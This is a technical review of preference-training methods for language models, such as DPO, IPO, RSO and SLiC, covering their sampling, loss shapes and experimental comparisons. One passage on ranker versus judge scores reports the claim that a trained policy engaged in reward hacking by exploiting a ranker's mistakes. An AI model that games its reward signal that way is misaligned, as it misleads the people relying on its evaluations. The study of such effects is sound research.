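Liu and colleagues treat estimating π* as density estimation, which means estimating a distribution from samples of it. Preference losses instead fit the probability of a label given a pair. The likelihood of a dataset is the probability of drawing its pairs times the probability of the labels given those pairs. For a fixed dataset, only the labels' probability depends on the policy's weights, so the source of the pairs doesn't affect which weights maximise the likelihood. Similarly, a researcher who fits a dose–response curve by logistic regression can choose the doses.

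DPO is therefore maximum likelihood estimation regardless of where its pairs come from. Liu and colleagues come close to saying this when they observe that their formula for the preference probability "does not depend on the distribution" of the two answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes this independence as an advantage of DPO because it allows training on other models' answers. If samples from π* were available, one could estimate π* by supervised fine-tuning on them, without labels.

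But a maximum-likelihood estimator can still give different results on different data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses DPO with unlimited comparisons and a policy that can be any distribution. It shows that the optimum is the same for every sampler that gives all answers a positive probability if and only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

If the model holds, the true rewards give the right probability for each pair separately, so they are optimal however the pairs are weighted. For the converse, suppose the optimum is the same for every sampler. If the sampler concentrates on a single pair, the optimum must match that pair's preference probability. The same argument applies to each pair, so one set of rewards fits all the pairs.

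The source of the pairs can therefore matter if the preferences do not fit any reward, the policy cannot represent the reward, or the data is limited.

### When no reward fits the preferences

In the earlier example, raters prefer A to B and A to C 55 per cent of the time, and B to C 99 per cent of the time. DPO and IPO rank answers by their average win rate against the dataset's answers, so the ranking depends on what the dataset contains. If the three answers are equally common, and each counts as tying with itself, A wins 53 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 65 per cent, because B nearly always beats C. If the dataset is instead 50 per cent A, 45 per cent B and 5 per cent C, A's win rate is 52.5 per cent and B's is 50. Removing bad answers from the data therefore puts the raters' favourite first in this example.

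This is a better argument for RSO than the one from maximum likelihood. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves a general version of it for IPO. Whenever one answer beats all others, some sampling distribution makes IPO rank that answer first, but no single distribution does so for every set of preferences. The distributions in the proof give more weight to preferred answers. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions on the preferences, sampling good answers more often widens IPO's gaps between answers, which makes the policy less varied.

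RSO doesn't reliably find a suitable distribution, though, because its rewards depend on a random baseline. If the baseline in this example is C, the sampler at β = 0.5 accepts A about once in 6,600 attempts.

### When the policy cannot represent the reward

In the earlier example from Gopalan and colleagues, answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The Bradley–Terry model holds, but the policy has only one parameter, θ. A positive θ favours A over B, and a negative θ does the reverse. Training mostly on comparisons of A with C lowered the average reward below its starting value of 2. The table adds other mixtures of comparisons, all with unlimited data and β = 10.

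| Comparisons in the data | θ after DPO | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| A with C only | 0.10 | 1.97 |
| A with B only | −0.05 | 2.02 |
| B with C only | −0.20 | 2.07 |
| All three pairs equally | −0.043 | 2.01 |
| *KL-penalised optimum for the true reward* | −0.05 | 2.02 |

The same raters and loss can thus make the policy worse, improve it by about the right amount, or move it four times too far. Gopalan and colleagues stress that wide coverage doesn't prevent this, since the reference model in the example gives every answer a probability of one third.

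RSO's sampler would help here. At β = 0.5 it draws B 87 per cent of the time, so 87 per cent of the pairs of different answers compare A with B and only 2 per cent compare A with C. The sampler favours comparisons between good answers, which move θ the right way in this example but are not guaranteed to do so in general.

Sampling from the current policy does come with a guarantee, at least for one loss. Suppose the rewards are known and training minimises (r(y) − r(y′) − βρ)², the loss that Fisch and colleagues use to match a policy to a reward model. Let e(y) = r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that the loss is (e(y) − e(y′))². If y and y′ are independent draws from the current policy, which one then holds fixed, the average gradient of the loss is

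−4β × (the average of e(y)·∇log π(y)),

and the average in brackets is the gradient of the KL-penalised objective. Each expected step therefore improves that objective, whether or not the policy can represent the reward. In the example, the starting policy makes all the pairs equally common, and the squared loss on those pairs gives θ = −0.05. The logistic loss comes close, at −0.043, but it gives less weight to errors on pairs with large reward differences.

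When the policy class is too small, the policy being trained may never reach π*, so this calculation favours pairs sampled from that policy over pairs sampled from π*.

Gopalan and colleagues keep the dataset and change the loss. AuxDPO, their method, adds a free variable δ to the implied reward of each answer, so the logistic loss is applied to βρ + δ_w − δ_l. A penalty discourages any δ that would change the first step of RLHF from the reference model. In the example, the true rewards (2, 3, 1) are the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can represent with θ = −0.05, and (2.5, 2.5, 1), which δ accounts for. The policy then reaches the right θ whatever the mixture of pairs.

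Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4 per cent of MMLU-Pro's difficult exam questions correctly before preference training. Training on UltraFeedback with DPO raised this to 27.1 per cent, with IPO to 31.7 and with AuxDPO to 39.3. It is unclear whether the theory explains AuxDPO's gain. AuxDPO adds two variables per training pair, far fewer in total than the model's weights, so the gradients of the training answers are probably linearly independent. If they are, only δ = 0 satisfies the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO can differ from DPO only by violating it.

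### With limited data

Even when the Bradley–Terry model holds and the policy can represent every reward, some comparisons are more useful than others. If raters prefer one answer with probability p, the information a comparison provides about the difference in rewards is p(1 − p). In the table of four answers, this is 0.235 for the two best answers and 0.045 for the best and the worst, so comparing the two best provides about five times as much information about the difference in their rewards.

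Drawing from π* supplies many such comparisons. It also provides the coverage that Agarwal and colleagues' bound requires, because the data then include the answers the optimal policy would write. But it supplies few comparisons with bad answers. In the four-answer table, the reference model writes the worst answer a quarter of the time, so 44 per cent of pairs drawn independently from it include that answer. Only 0.35 per cent of pairs drawn independently from π* at β = 0.5 do, so training on them provides little direct signal against the worst answer.

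Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, calculate how many comparisons each approach needs. They assume the Bradley–Terry model and a simple policy class that contains π*. C measures how poorly the starting policy's answers cover those of π*, and ε is the acceptable error in the policy's parameters. In the worst case, a method that uses only pairs from the starting policy needs about C/ε² comparisons. Repeated rounds of DPO, each on new pairs from the latest policy, need only about C·log(1/ε), plus a term of order 1/ε² that doesn't involve C. With C = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, C/ε² is a million and C·log(1/ε) is about 23,000, leaving out constants and the dependence on the range of rewards.

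Fewer comparisons are needed because the policy improves between rounds. A first batch of about C comparisons brings the policy somewhat closer to π*. Its next answers cover π* better, so the next batch is more informative. Kim and colleagues also construct a sampler that removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds. It draws half its pairs from the current policy and half from a precomputed, fixed distribution that spreads comparisons over all kinds of answers. So even in this idealised setting, sampling only from the best available policy isn't the most efficient choice. The sampler requires known numerical features for every answer, which a language model doesn't provide in this form.

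These results count queries to an annotator whose judgements follow the true preferences. RSO queries its own ranker, which requires no further human effort but adds no information about what people prefer. Sampling more pairs can at best make the policy match the ranker, including its mistakes.

Shi and colleagues count training steps instead of comparisons. They assume bounded rewards, the Bradley–Terry model, one free parameter per answer and exact gradients. If every pair is equally common, the error in the implied reward differences is at most 0.588ᵀ after T steps, so 18 steps bring it below 0.0001. Their mixed samplers converge quadratically, so each step roughly squares the error once it is small.

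One of these samplers combines uniform pairs with pairs that contain one answer drawn in proportion to exp(r) and another drawn in proportion to exp(−r). For a reward difference of Δ, the combined weight of a pair is

2 + exp(Δ) + exp(−Δ) = 1/σ′(Δ),

where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. The logistic loss gives weak gradients on lopsided pairs because the sigmoid is flat there, and this weighting cancels the effect. A pair with Δ = 1 gets a weight of 5.1, compared with 4 for a tie.

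This sampler pairs good answers with bad ones, whereas RSO tries to draw two good answers. The two approaches conflict less than they appear to. With exact gradients there is no noise, so emphasising comparisons that carry little information does no harm. In practice the rewards are unknown, and Shi and colleagues replace them with the policy's own implied rewards. They report improving on DPO by more than 7.4 per cent on a safety dataset. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also studies training dynamics and finds, in a simplified model, that frequent high-quality answers strengthen DPO's gradient.

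### Sampling from the policy as it changes

Online variants of these losses, like RSO, are meant to train on answers close to those of π*. RSO reweights the reference model's answers once, before training, whereas online variants draw new pairs from the current policy, so the pairs move towards π* if the policy does. In that case, the limit on how far 64 candidates can shift the data applies within a single round at most.

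*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024) applies this approach to DPO, IPO and SLiC. At each step, the current policy generates two answers to a prompt, another language model picks the better one, and the policy is updated using one of the three losses. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes the three methods as one algorithm with interchangeable loss functions. The loss can therefore be chosen separately from the sampler in online training, as it can in RSO.

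The preference model in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* supplies probabilities instead of single labels. If it gives the first answer a 70 per cent chance of winning, the training loss is 0.7 times the loss with that answer labelled preferred plus 0.3 times the loss with the labels reversed. This preserves the strength of the preference, which a single label would lose. In all these methods, the gradient treats the sampled answers as fixed data and leaves out how changing the policy would change what it samples.

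Going online affects the target of DPO and IPO differently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual KL-penalised optimum remains a stationary point of online DPO. IPO's optimum depends on which answers the policy competes against, and online the competitor is the policy itself. A stationary policy must therefore satisfy

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ),

with π on both sides. The paper proves that this is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the raters' preference and each pays a KL penalty. At this equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its policy alone.

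A variant called IPO-MD draws pairs from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. It averages the two models' log-probabilities for each token, with a weight of 0.125 or 0.25 on the reference model in the experiments. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) instead actively chooses which pairs to have judged. With DPO's loss held fixed, this took fewer judgements than passive online sampling to reach a given win rate.

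Feedback between the policy and its data can also destabilise training. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80 per cent of the time, and the reference model is uniform. If 60 per cent of the dataset's answers are A and the rest are split equally, DPO at β = 1 gives C a probability of 0.51, A 0.31 and B 0.19, because raters usually prefer C to A, the most common answer. If C then dominated the next dataset, training would favour B, and training on a dataset dominated by B would favour A.

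*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that online IPO can circle in this way without converging. For these preferences, with a fixed uniform reference model and all pairs drawn from the current policy, this happens when τ is below 0.17. Online IPO converges if τ is larger or if a large enough share of the pairs comes from a fixed source.

Many pipelines also replace the reference model with the latest policy after each round, which has a stronger effect. As Kim and colleagues point out, each round multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/β), so after K rounds it is π_ref·exp(K·r/β), up to normalisation. Five rounds at β = 0.5 are therefore equivalent to one at β = 0.1. In the two-answer example, this raises B's probability from 0.65 to 0.9998. With enough rounds, any policy collapses onto its highest-reward answer. Keeping the original reference model avoids this compounding.

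*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* also simulates IPO's repeated updates on sets of four answers, with preferences built from the human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset. The preferences were cyclic in 118 sets and consistently ordered in 4,924. Relying more on the latest policy as the reference model increased the oscillations in the cyclic sets and pushed the policies in the ordered sets towards a single answer. The same happened when updates were more aggressive or more of the pairs came from the current policy. The simulations compute each update exactly instead of training a language model, so they don't show how many rounds a real pipeline could run before either problem appeared.

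## Experiments that change only the loss or only the pairs

The loss and the source of the pairs are separate choices, so an experimenter can change one and keep the other fixed. In 2023, Liu and colleagues trained a policy with each combination of three losses and three sources of pairs. Their main policy was T5-large, which has 770 million parameters and was small even for 2023. Researchers have since repeated parts of the design on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

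### Three losses and three sources of pairs

The losses are DPO's logistic loss on ρ, the normalised hinge loss on ρ, and SLiC's hinge loss on the policy gap, without SLiC's supervised term. "Original" pairs are human comparisons from the public datasets of answers that other models wrote. For "sampled" pairs, the fine-tuned model writes eight answers per prompt and the 11-billion-parameter ranker labels four pairs of them. For "rejection-sampled" pairs, the RSO sampler picks the eight answers from 64 candidates, and the ranker labels pairs in the same way.

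Liu and colleagues ran all nine combinations on Reddit summaries and on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues. The judge was PaLM 2-L, a large Google model that played no part in training. It compared each output with the reference text from the fine-tuning data. Each comparison was judged eight times, four of them with the order of the two texts reversed. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the policy won.

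| Loss | Summaries: original | Summaries: sampled | Summaries: rejection-sampled | Dialogue: original | Dialogue: sampled | Dialogue: rejection-sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic on ρ (DPO) | 67.7 | 69.0 | 71.9 | 24.0 | 39.6 | 41.0 |
| Normalised hinge on ρ | 66.6 | 68.5 | 70.8 | 22.9 | 36.0 | 38.6 |
| Hinge on the policy gap (SLiC) | 60.5 | 67.3 | 69.3 | 15.7 | 30.7 | 32.6 |

Subtracting neighbouring cells separates the effects. Each range below covers the three cells in which one can make the same change.

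| Change | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs → sampled pairs | +1.3 to +6.8 | +13.1 to +15.6 |
| Sampled pairs → rejection-sampled pairs | +1.9 to +2.8 | +1.4 to +2.6 |
| Logistic → normalised hinge | −0.6 to −1.1 | −1.1 to −3.6 |
| Normalised hinge → hinge without the reference model | −1.1 to −6.1 | −5.3 to −7.2 |

On dialogue, replacing the original pairs with sampled ones has a far larger effect than any other change. The shape of the loss has the smallest effect of any change on summaries and little effect on dialogue. Removing the reference model hurts performance more than changing the shape does in all six columns, as we would expect from the two invented pairs in the earlier comparison of losses.

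The smallest of these differences are probably noise. A second table in the paper lists the logistic loss with sampled pairs again, with the same score from the ranker but 68.5 instead of 69.0 from PaLM 2-L. If this is the same model judged twice, judging alone can shift a result by half a point, which is nearly as large as the gap between the logistic loss and the normalised hinge on those pairs.

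The step from original to sampled pairs also changes several things at once: the source of the answers, the labeller, the number of pairs and, for summaries, the prompts. Four pairs for each of the 117,000 fine-tuning prompts would make about 470,000 pairs, compared with 93,000 human comparisons. The number of pairs seems to matter little, though. When Liu and colleagues paired up all 64 candidates for each prompt instead of eight, the win rate on summaries was 68.8, compared with 68.5.

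The comparison between sampled and rejection-sampled pairs is cleaner, because only the choice of the eight answers changes. Rejection sampling adds 1.4 to 2.8 points, but on summaries a much simpler procedure achieves most of that gain. Running SLiC's knockout tournament, which also favours highly ranked answers, on all 64 candidates gave a win rate of 71.1, compared with 71.9 for rejection sampling. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from favouring good answers, with the exact acceptance rule adding little.

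Dropping the pairwise loss lowers scores substantially. RAFT, a baseline that fine-tunes only on the best sampled answer, scored 53.8 on summaries and 25.0 on dialogue, both about 15 points below the scores from training with DPO's loss on sampled pairs.

### High scores from the ranker and low scores from the judge

On summaries, SLiC's hinge came last with PaLM 2-L but first with the ranker.

| Loss | Ranker: original | Ranker: sampled | Ranker: rejection-sampled |
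|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic on ρ | 84.4 | 88.6 | 92.4 |
| Normalised hinge on ρ | 83.9 | 88.0 | 92.8 |
| Hinge on the policy gap | 86.9 | 90.2 | 93.4 |

Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the policy learned to exploit the ranker's mistakes. That explanation is incomplete, because the hinge had the same advantage on original pairs, where human raters supplied the labels and the ranker only chose which checkpoint to keep. A separate "gold" reward model, based on PaLM 2-S and trained on the same human comparisons, also scored the hinge highest for every source of pairs. Both reward models may have learned a feature of the human labels, such as a bias towards longer summaries, that is weaker in PaLM 2-L. On dialogue, however, the hinge came last by all three measures.

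### Model size, settings and a new task

Liu's group repeated the comparison of pairs with an 11-billion-parameter T5 policy and the logistic loss. On summaries, the win rates were 85.0 per cent with original pairs, 85.7 with sampled pairs and 86.0 with rejection-sampled pairs. On dialogue, they were 52.8, 66.8 and 70.3. The gains from original to rejection-sampled pairs are 1.0 and 17.5 percentage points, which the paper reports as relative improvements over DPO of 1.1 and 33.1 per cent. Using the larger policy raised DPO's win rate on the original pairs by 17 points on summaries and 29 on dialogue, more than any single change of loss or pairs did.

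The sweeps of β and the slope γ were coarse. With γ fixed at 0.05 in the loss, the best β for the sampler was 0.5, out of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5. With β fixed at 0.5 in the sampler, the best γ was 0.05, out of 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5. Both sweeps used summaries and the ranker's own scores, so they could have favoured settings that exploit the ranker. The main grid used γ = 0.05 for every loss. Loss shapes differ in how strongly they restrain the policy at a given γ, so some of the logistic loss's lead over the normalised hinge may come from γ = 0.05 suiting it better.

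Liu's group dropped SLiC's supervised term after testing it with weights of 0, 0.5, 5, 50 and 500. The judge's win rates were 67.3%, 67.6%, 67.8%, 67.8% and 67.4% respectively. The result at 500 is odd because, according to the printed formula, the supervised term should then far outweigh the hinge term and keep the policy close to its starting point. The code may therefore have scaled the two terms differently.

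The losses ranked in a different order when tested on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The starting model had been trained to summarise only Reddit posts, and the ranker had been trained only on Reddit comparisons.

| Loss | Original Reddit pairs | Sampled news summaries | Rejection-sampled news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic on ρ | 37.4 | 38.6 | 39.7 |
| Normalised hinge on ρ | 33.9 | 40.6 | 42.2 |
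| Hinge on the policy gap | 33.6 | 33.2 | 35.5 |

The normalised hinge beats the logistic loss by 2.0 and 2.5 points on the two kinds of sampled pairs but trails it by 3.5 points on the original pairs. Its small deficit in the main grid is therefore not a stable property of the loss. Rejection-sampled pairs still give the best results for all three losses.

### Human ratings

Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare answers from policies trained with the same loss on pairs from three different sources. Three raters saw each set of three answers, one from each policy, scored every answer from 1 to 5 and chose the best. The table gives each policy's share of first choices, with its average score in brackets.

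| Task and loss | Original | Sampled | Rejection-sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, logistic | 21% (3.84) | 10% (3.74) | 48% (4.02) |
| Summaries, normalised hinge | 21% (3.80) | 11% (3.68) | 46% (3.97) |
| Dialogue, logistic | 15% (3.04) | 22% (3.21) | 31% (3.37) |
| Dialogue, normalised hinge | 13% (3.33) | 22% (3.56) | 33% (3.60) |

The human raters and PaLM 2-L both rated rejection-sampled pairs best. On summaries, PaLM 2-L rated sampled pairs 1 to 2 points above original pairs, but the human raters chose the policy trained on original pairs about twice as often and gave it higher scores. By the human raters' judgement, sampling summaries from the fine-tuned model and labelling them with a ranker improved on the original pairs only when the sampler also selected for quality.

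On dialogue, the relative size of the steps is also different in the human ratings. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, moving to sampled pairs improved the logistic loss by 16 points and rejection sampling improved it by 1. In the human scores, the two gains are almost equal (0.17 and 0.16). The scores are a better guide to size than first choices, which exaggerate small but consistent differences because an answer that is always slightly better wins every time. However, the scores are probably noisy, because only 47 raters took part, with a median of 16 tasks each.

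PaLM 2-L rated dialogue responses from models trained with the logistic loss above those from models trained with the normalised hinge, but human scores were higher for the normalised hinge with every source of pairs. Raters never compared the two losses side by side, so different prompts or stricter raters could explain the difference in human scores. The paper concludes that neither loss is clearly better.

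### Original and sampled pairs under SLiC

A few months earlier, Zhao and colleagues had kept SLiC's loss fixed and compared original pairs with sampled pairs. They used a policy of the same size on Reddit summaries and the ranker as the judge. Reference summaries averaged 27 words.

| Training pairs | Labeller | Win rate over the reference | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | – | 45.0% | 23.6 |
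| Original | Human raters | 82.9% | 41.0 |
| Sampled | Reward model | 82.4% | 38.4 |
| Sampled | Ranker | 86.2% | 38.0 |

Sampled pairs beat original pairs by 3.3 points, but only when the same ranker labelled the pairs and judged the result. With labels from a reward model that scores one summary at a time, sampled pairs did slightly worse than original pairs. The reward model agreed with human raters on 71 per cent of comparisons, and the ranker agreed with them on 73 per cent, so a large difference in label quality is unlikely to explain the different results.

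Training on the original pairs was also less stable. The loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer, so the result in the table depends on stopping at a good checkpoint. Training on sampled pairs converged. Zhao and colleagues suspect that answers from other models, which the policy would rarely write itself, caused the summaries to lengthen.

The missing reference model may have contributed. Longer texts tend to have lower log-probabilities, so SLiC's hinge gives full weight to pairs whose preferred summary is the longer one and often no weight to the others. The pairs that affect training are then mostly those where the longer summary was preferred, even if raters have no overall preference for length. Answers sampled from one model should vary less in length than answers from several, which would reduce this imbalance.

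Increasing the number of candidates per prompt from 8 to 64 raised the win rate only from 86.2 to 86.4 per cent, while the summaries grew from 38.0 to 40.5 words. An 11-billion-parameter policy reached 96.1 per cent with eight candidates. Fine-tuning only on the preferred summaries from the human comparisons, without a pairwise loss, did much worse, at 51.7 per cent.

### Six losses over a range of β

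Tang and colleagues compared a wider range of losses, the six in the GPO family, on Reddit summaries and tuned β for each one. All six losses act on ρ, so the results don't show the effect of removing the reference model.

Their first experiment replaced the human labels with those of an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which then served as the "golden" standard. This removes any mismatch between the labels and the evaluation. For each loss and β, they trained T5 policies for 20,000 steps at two learning rates and tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. The opponent was a policy trained online with the golden model. (The paper gives the size of the trained policies as 110 million parameters in one place and 700 million in another.)

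Under all six losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. The curves looked alike, with peaks of similar height at a similar divergence. The exponential loss seemed slightly ahead, but Tang and colleagues doubt that the difference is statistically significant.

The β that led to the peak was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and about 10 for most of the others, because the squared losses restrain drift more strongly at a given β. These values are rough, and in the paper's breakdown for the logistic loss, the best β is nearer 1. With that loss, the policy soon passed the peak at β = 0.01, while at β = 100 it stayed too close to the reference model to reach the peak.

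Testing all six losses at a single large β would therefore have shown differences that tuning removes. Liu and colleagues' grid uses a single slope, so tuning could remove differences found there too.

In the second experiment, the policies trained on the human labels, and a PaLM 2 model compared their summaries with those of the fine-tuned model on 2,000 posts. All six losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, reached similar win rates, and got worse quickly at larger values. They were also roughly even when their policies were compared with each other at β = 0.1. However, when β is small, the losses barely differ in how far they let the policy drift, so this comparison was made where they behave most alike.

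### Larger models and repeated runs

All three sets of experiments came from Google in 2023 and early 2024, and every author of SLiC-HF is also an author of RSO. The experiments all use the Reddit data and T5 models, and mostly use judges from the PaLM 2 family. The nine-cell grid has no error bars. Independent work on newer models is therefore valuable even if it covers only part of the design.

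Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA ran the most careful of these studies, *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, sampled several answers to each of 120,000 user prompts, and scored the answers with a 340-billion-parameter reward model. They used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and another, chosen at random, as the rejected one. The same reward model judged the trained policies, so the experiment measures how well each loss optimises a known standard. The table gives win rates over the fine-tuned model, with 95 per cent confidence intervals from three runs at the smaller size.

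| Loss | 8B, user prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, user prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 71.6 ± 2.0 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| SimPO | 71.6 ± 1.1 | 72.0 ± 1.6 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| KTO | 65.8 ± 3.0 | 62.8 ± 1.7 | 68.9 | 68.2 |
| Logistic, with reward targets | 69.1 ± 1.5 | 72.8 ± 0.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| Squared, with reward targets | 63.3 ± 1.3 | 62.8 ± 0.2 | 72.1 | 73.7 |

The last two rows differ only in the shape of the loss. Both losses pull βρ towards a multiple of the difference between the two answers' rewards, but they measure the distance from that target differently. The squared loss is 6 to 10 points worse at 8 billion parameters, well outside the confidence intervals, and about 7 points worse at 70 billion. Sun and colleagues tuned each method's hyperparameters.

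This is the clearest evidence that shape can matter. It also goes against the prediction of Agarwal and colleagues, who favour the squared loss for its constant curvature. One possible reason is that a squared loss penalises an error equally whether the target is small or large. If the target is 6 and the score is 4, the logistic loss compares two probabilities close to 1, so its gradient is small. The squared loss has the same gradient as it would for an error of 2 on a pair with a target near 0. The result doesn't transfer directly to IPO, whose target is the same for every pair.

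Sun and colleagues then replaced the fixed dataset of answers with answers sampled during training. With four answers per prompt, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on user prompts from 70.2 to 78.6 under the logistic version and from 60.1 to 77.9 under the squared version, nearly closing the gap between them. At 70 billion parameters, the logistic version gained 8.6 points and the squared version 2.4, and a gap of 7 points remained. Using four answers per prompt instead of two made no consistent difference.

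The choice of labeller had the largest effect. When the online methods used a reward model trained only on the preference pairs, both fell to 57.3 per cent, well below offline DPO.

### DPO and SLiC on the same pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, trained five models with both DPO and SLiC on identical pairs from UltraFeedback. They were mainly studying how to select pairs. Their rule measures the current model's implied reward margin on each pair and how much the pair's loss falls when a copy of the model trains on validation data, and it keeps the pair if neither value is very small or very large. They also trained the two largest models on the discarded pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates over the fine-tuned model on AlpacaEval, judged by a language model.

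| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B: DPO | Llama 3.1 8B: SLiC | Qwen3 8B: DPO | Qwen3 8B: SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4 | 72.1 | 63.9 | 59.7 |
| Selected (64%) | 87.1 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 67.6 |
| Discarded (36%) | 61.2 | 59.4 | 58.3 | 55.8 |

DPO leads in every row, by 2 to 8 points. Changing the pairs shifts DPO's win rate by 26 points on Llama and 13 on Qwen. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the data, because the selected and discarded sets were chosen to differ as much as possible, and the discarded set is also smaller. Training Llama with DPO on a random 64 per cent of the pairs gave a win rate of 75.9, so removing about a third of the data lowers the win rate by only 2 or 3 points.

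On UltraFeedback's own test prompts, DPO beat SLiC by 1.5 to 6.9 points for all five models, including three Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This fits the differences between rows in Liu and colleagues' grid, but the published form of SLiC also drops the reference model, so one can't attribute the lead to the hinge loss.

Zhang and colleagues also tested RS-DPO, which generates new pairs from the fine-tuned model by a form of rejection sampling. Compared with DPO on all the UltraFeedback pairs, it raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 78.4 to 84.8 for Llama and from 63.9 to 74.1 for Qwen. On UltraFeedback's test prompts, it gained 3.5 points for Qwen and lost 1.6 for Llama. This comparison is the nearest modern counterpart to the rows of the 2023 grid, and a model's own answers again usually made better training pairs. However, selecting from the existing pairs worked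 about as well and required no new answers.

Two smaller tests swapped the loss inside a larger method. *POPI* (2025), which personalises a model using written summaries of a user's preferences, found comparable results with IPO and DPO. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) removed the cut-off from a hinge-type ranking loss, so training kept widening the gap on pairs already in the right order. The share of problems solved fell by about 3 percentage points, a mild drop given that Rafailov and colleagues had reported that a model can degenerate under this kind of loss.

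### Changing the pairs under a fixed loss

Other experiments keep the loss fixed and examine what makes a pair useful. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred answers and much less on that of the rejected answers. This agrees with the gains from rejection sampling and from tournaments over 64 candidates, both of which add better preferred answers to the data. It also suggests that widening the contrast within pairs often helps because a wider contrast usually comes with a better preferred answer.

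*AIR* (2025) studied datasets in which half the answers came from the model being trained and half from other models. Mixing the two sources freely improved the average benchmark score from 42.6 to 44.6. When the model's own answers were all preferred or all rejected, performance fell substantially, although the overall proportions were the same. *AIR* argues that DPO suppresses the model's own outputs when they are always rejected, but this can't explain the fall when they are always preferred. A simpler explanation for both cases is that when the source of an answer perfectly predicts its label, the policy can lower the loss by learning to recognise the source's style, without learning anything about quality.

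Even varying one setting may change several things. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own answers and varied the number of samples per prompt from one to seven. Win rates stayed between 43.9 and 46.0 per cent, with no trend. But the number of usable pairs rose from 6,733 to 68,819, which also increased the number of updates, so according to the paper its sweeps do not isolate one factor. Harm from longer training could have offset a benefit from more samples.

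### The effect of the learning rate and β

Experiments that hold both the loss and the pairs fixed show how much hyperparameters alone can change the results. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with DPO on one dataset, changing only the learning rate and β. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win 84.5 per cent of direct comparisons with the worst. The whole benefit of DPO over the fine-tuned model was 176 points, or a win rate of 73.3 per cent, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO.

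The best settings also depend on the benchmark. For the same model, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ gave the best chat scores, while 2 × 10⁻⁶ gave the best scores on fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning, both with β = 0.01. Validation loss is little help in choosing settings. Its rank correlation with the benchmark results was below 0.2, and for the smallest model, the settings with the lowest validation loss had the worst chat scores.

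If a study gives two losses the same learning rate and β, one may do better only because those settings suit it better. Studies that change only the pairs face the same problem. Mahadik and colleagues found that good settings for one preference dataset do not reliably carry over to another. If the settings stay fixed, the comparison will understate the value of new pairs when the settings suit the original pairs better, and overstate it when they suit the new ones better.

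## Comparisons across many losses and training recipes

Papers that introduce a preference loss usually report that it beats DPO. Each paper uses its own starting model, data and settings, so the reported gains are hard to compare. Several groups have since trained models with many different losses under the same conditions. Some of these losses change the score as well as the curve applied to it, and one does not need pairs.

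### SimPO, ORPO and KTO

SimPO replaces each answer's log-probability with the average per token and subtracts a target margin m:

−log σ( β·[log π(y_w|x)/|y_w| − log π(y_l|x)/|y_l|] − m ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. Without a reference model, β is only a slope and has no connection to a KL penalty. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −120, and the rejected answer has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −70. The policy gap is −50, which SLiC's hinge treats as a large error. The averages are −0.6 and −0.7, so under SimPO the preferred answer already leads by 0.1. With β = 2 and m = 1, the loss is still 1.17, and it falls below log 2 only once the lead exceeds 0.5.

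Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), which Jiwoo Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a base model in one stage, without separate supervised fine-tuning. Let p(y) be the exponential of the average log-probability per token. The loss is

−log p(y_w) − λ·log σ( log[p(y_w)/(1 − p(y_w))] − log[p(y_l)/(1 − p(y_l))] ).

ORPO's first term imitates the preferred answer, and its second compares the odds of the two answers. In the example, p is 0.55 for the preferred answer and 0.50 for the rejected one, and their log-odds differ by 0.21. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025) show in *RainbowPO* that when the two averages are close, this difference is roughly SimPO's difference divided by 1 − p(y_l), or 0.1/0.5 here. ORPO's second term is therefore similar to SimPO without a margin, with a steeper slope when the rejected answer is likely. This similarity depends on the averaging, because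 the raw probability of a 100-token answer is so close to zero that its log-odds and log-probability are practically equal. Without averaging, the term would act on the policy gap.

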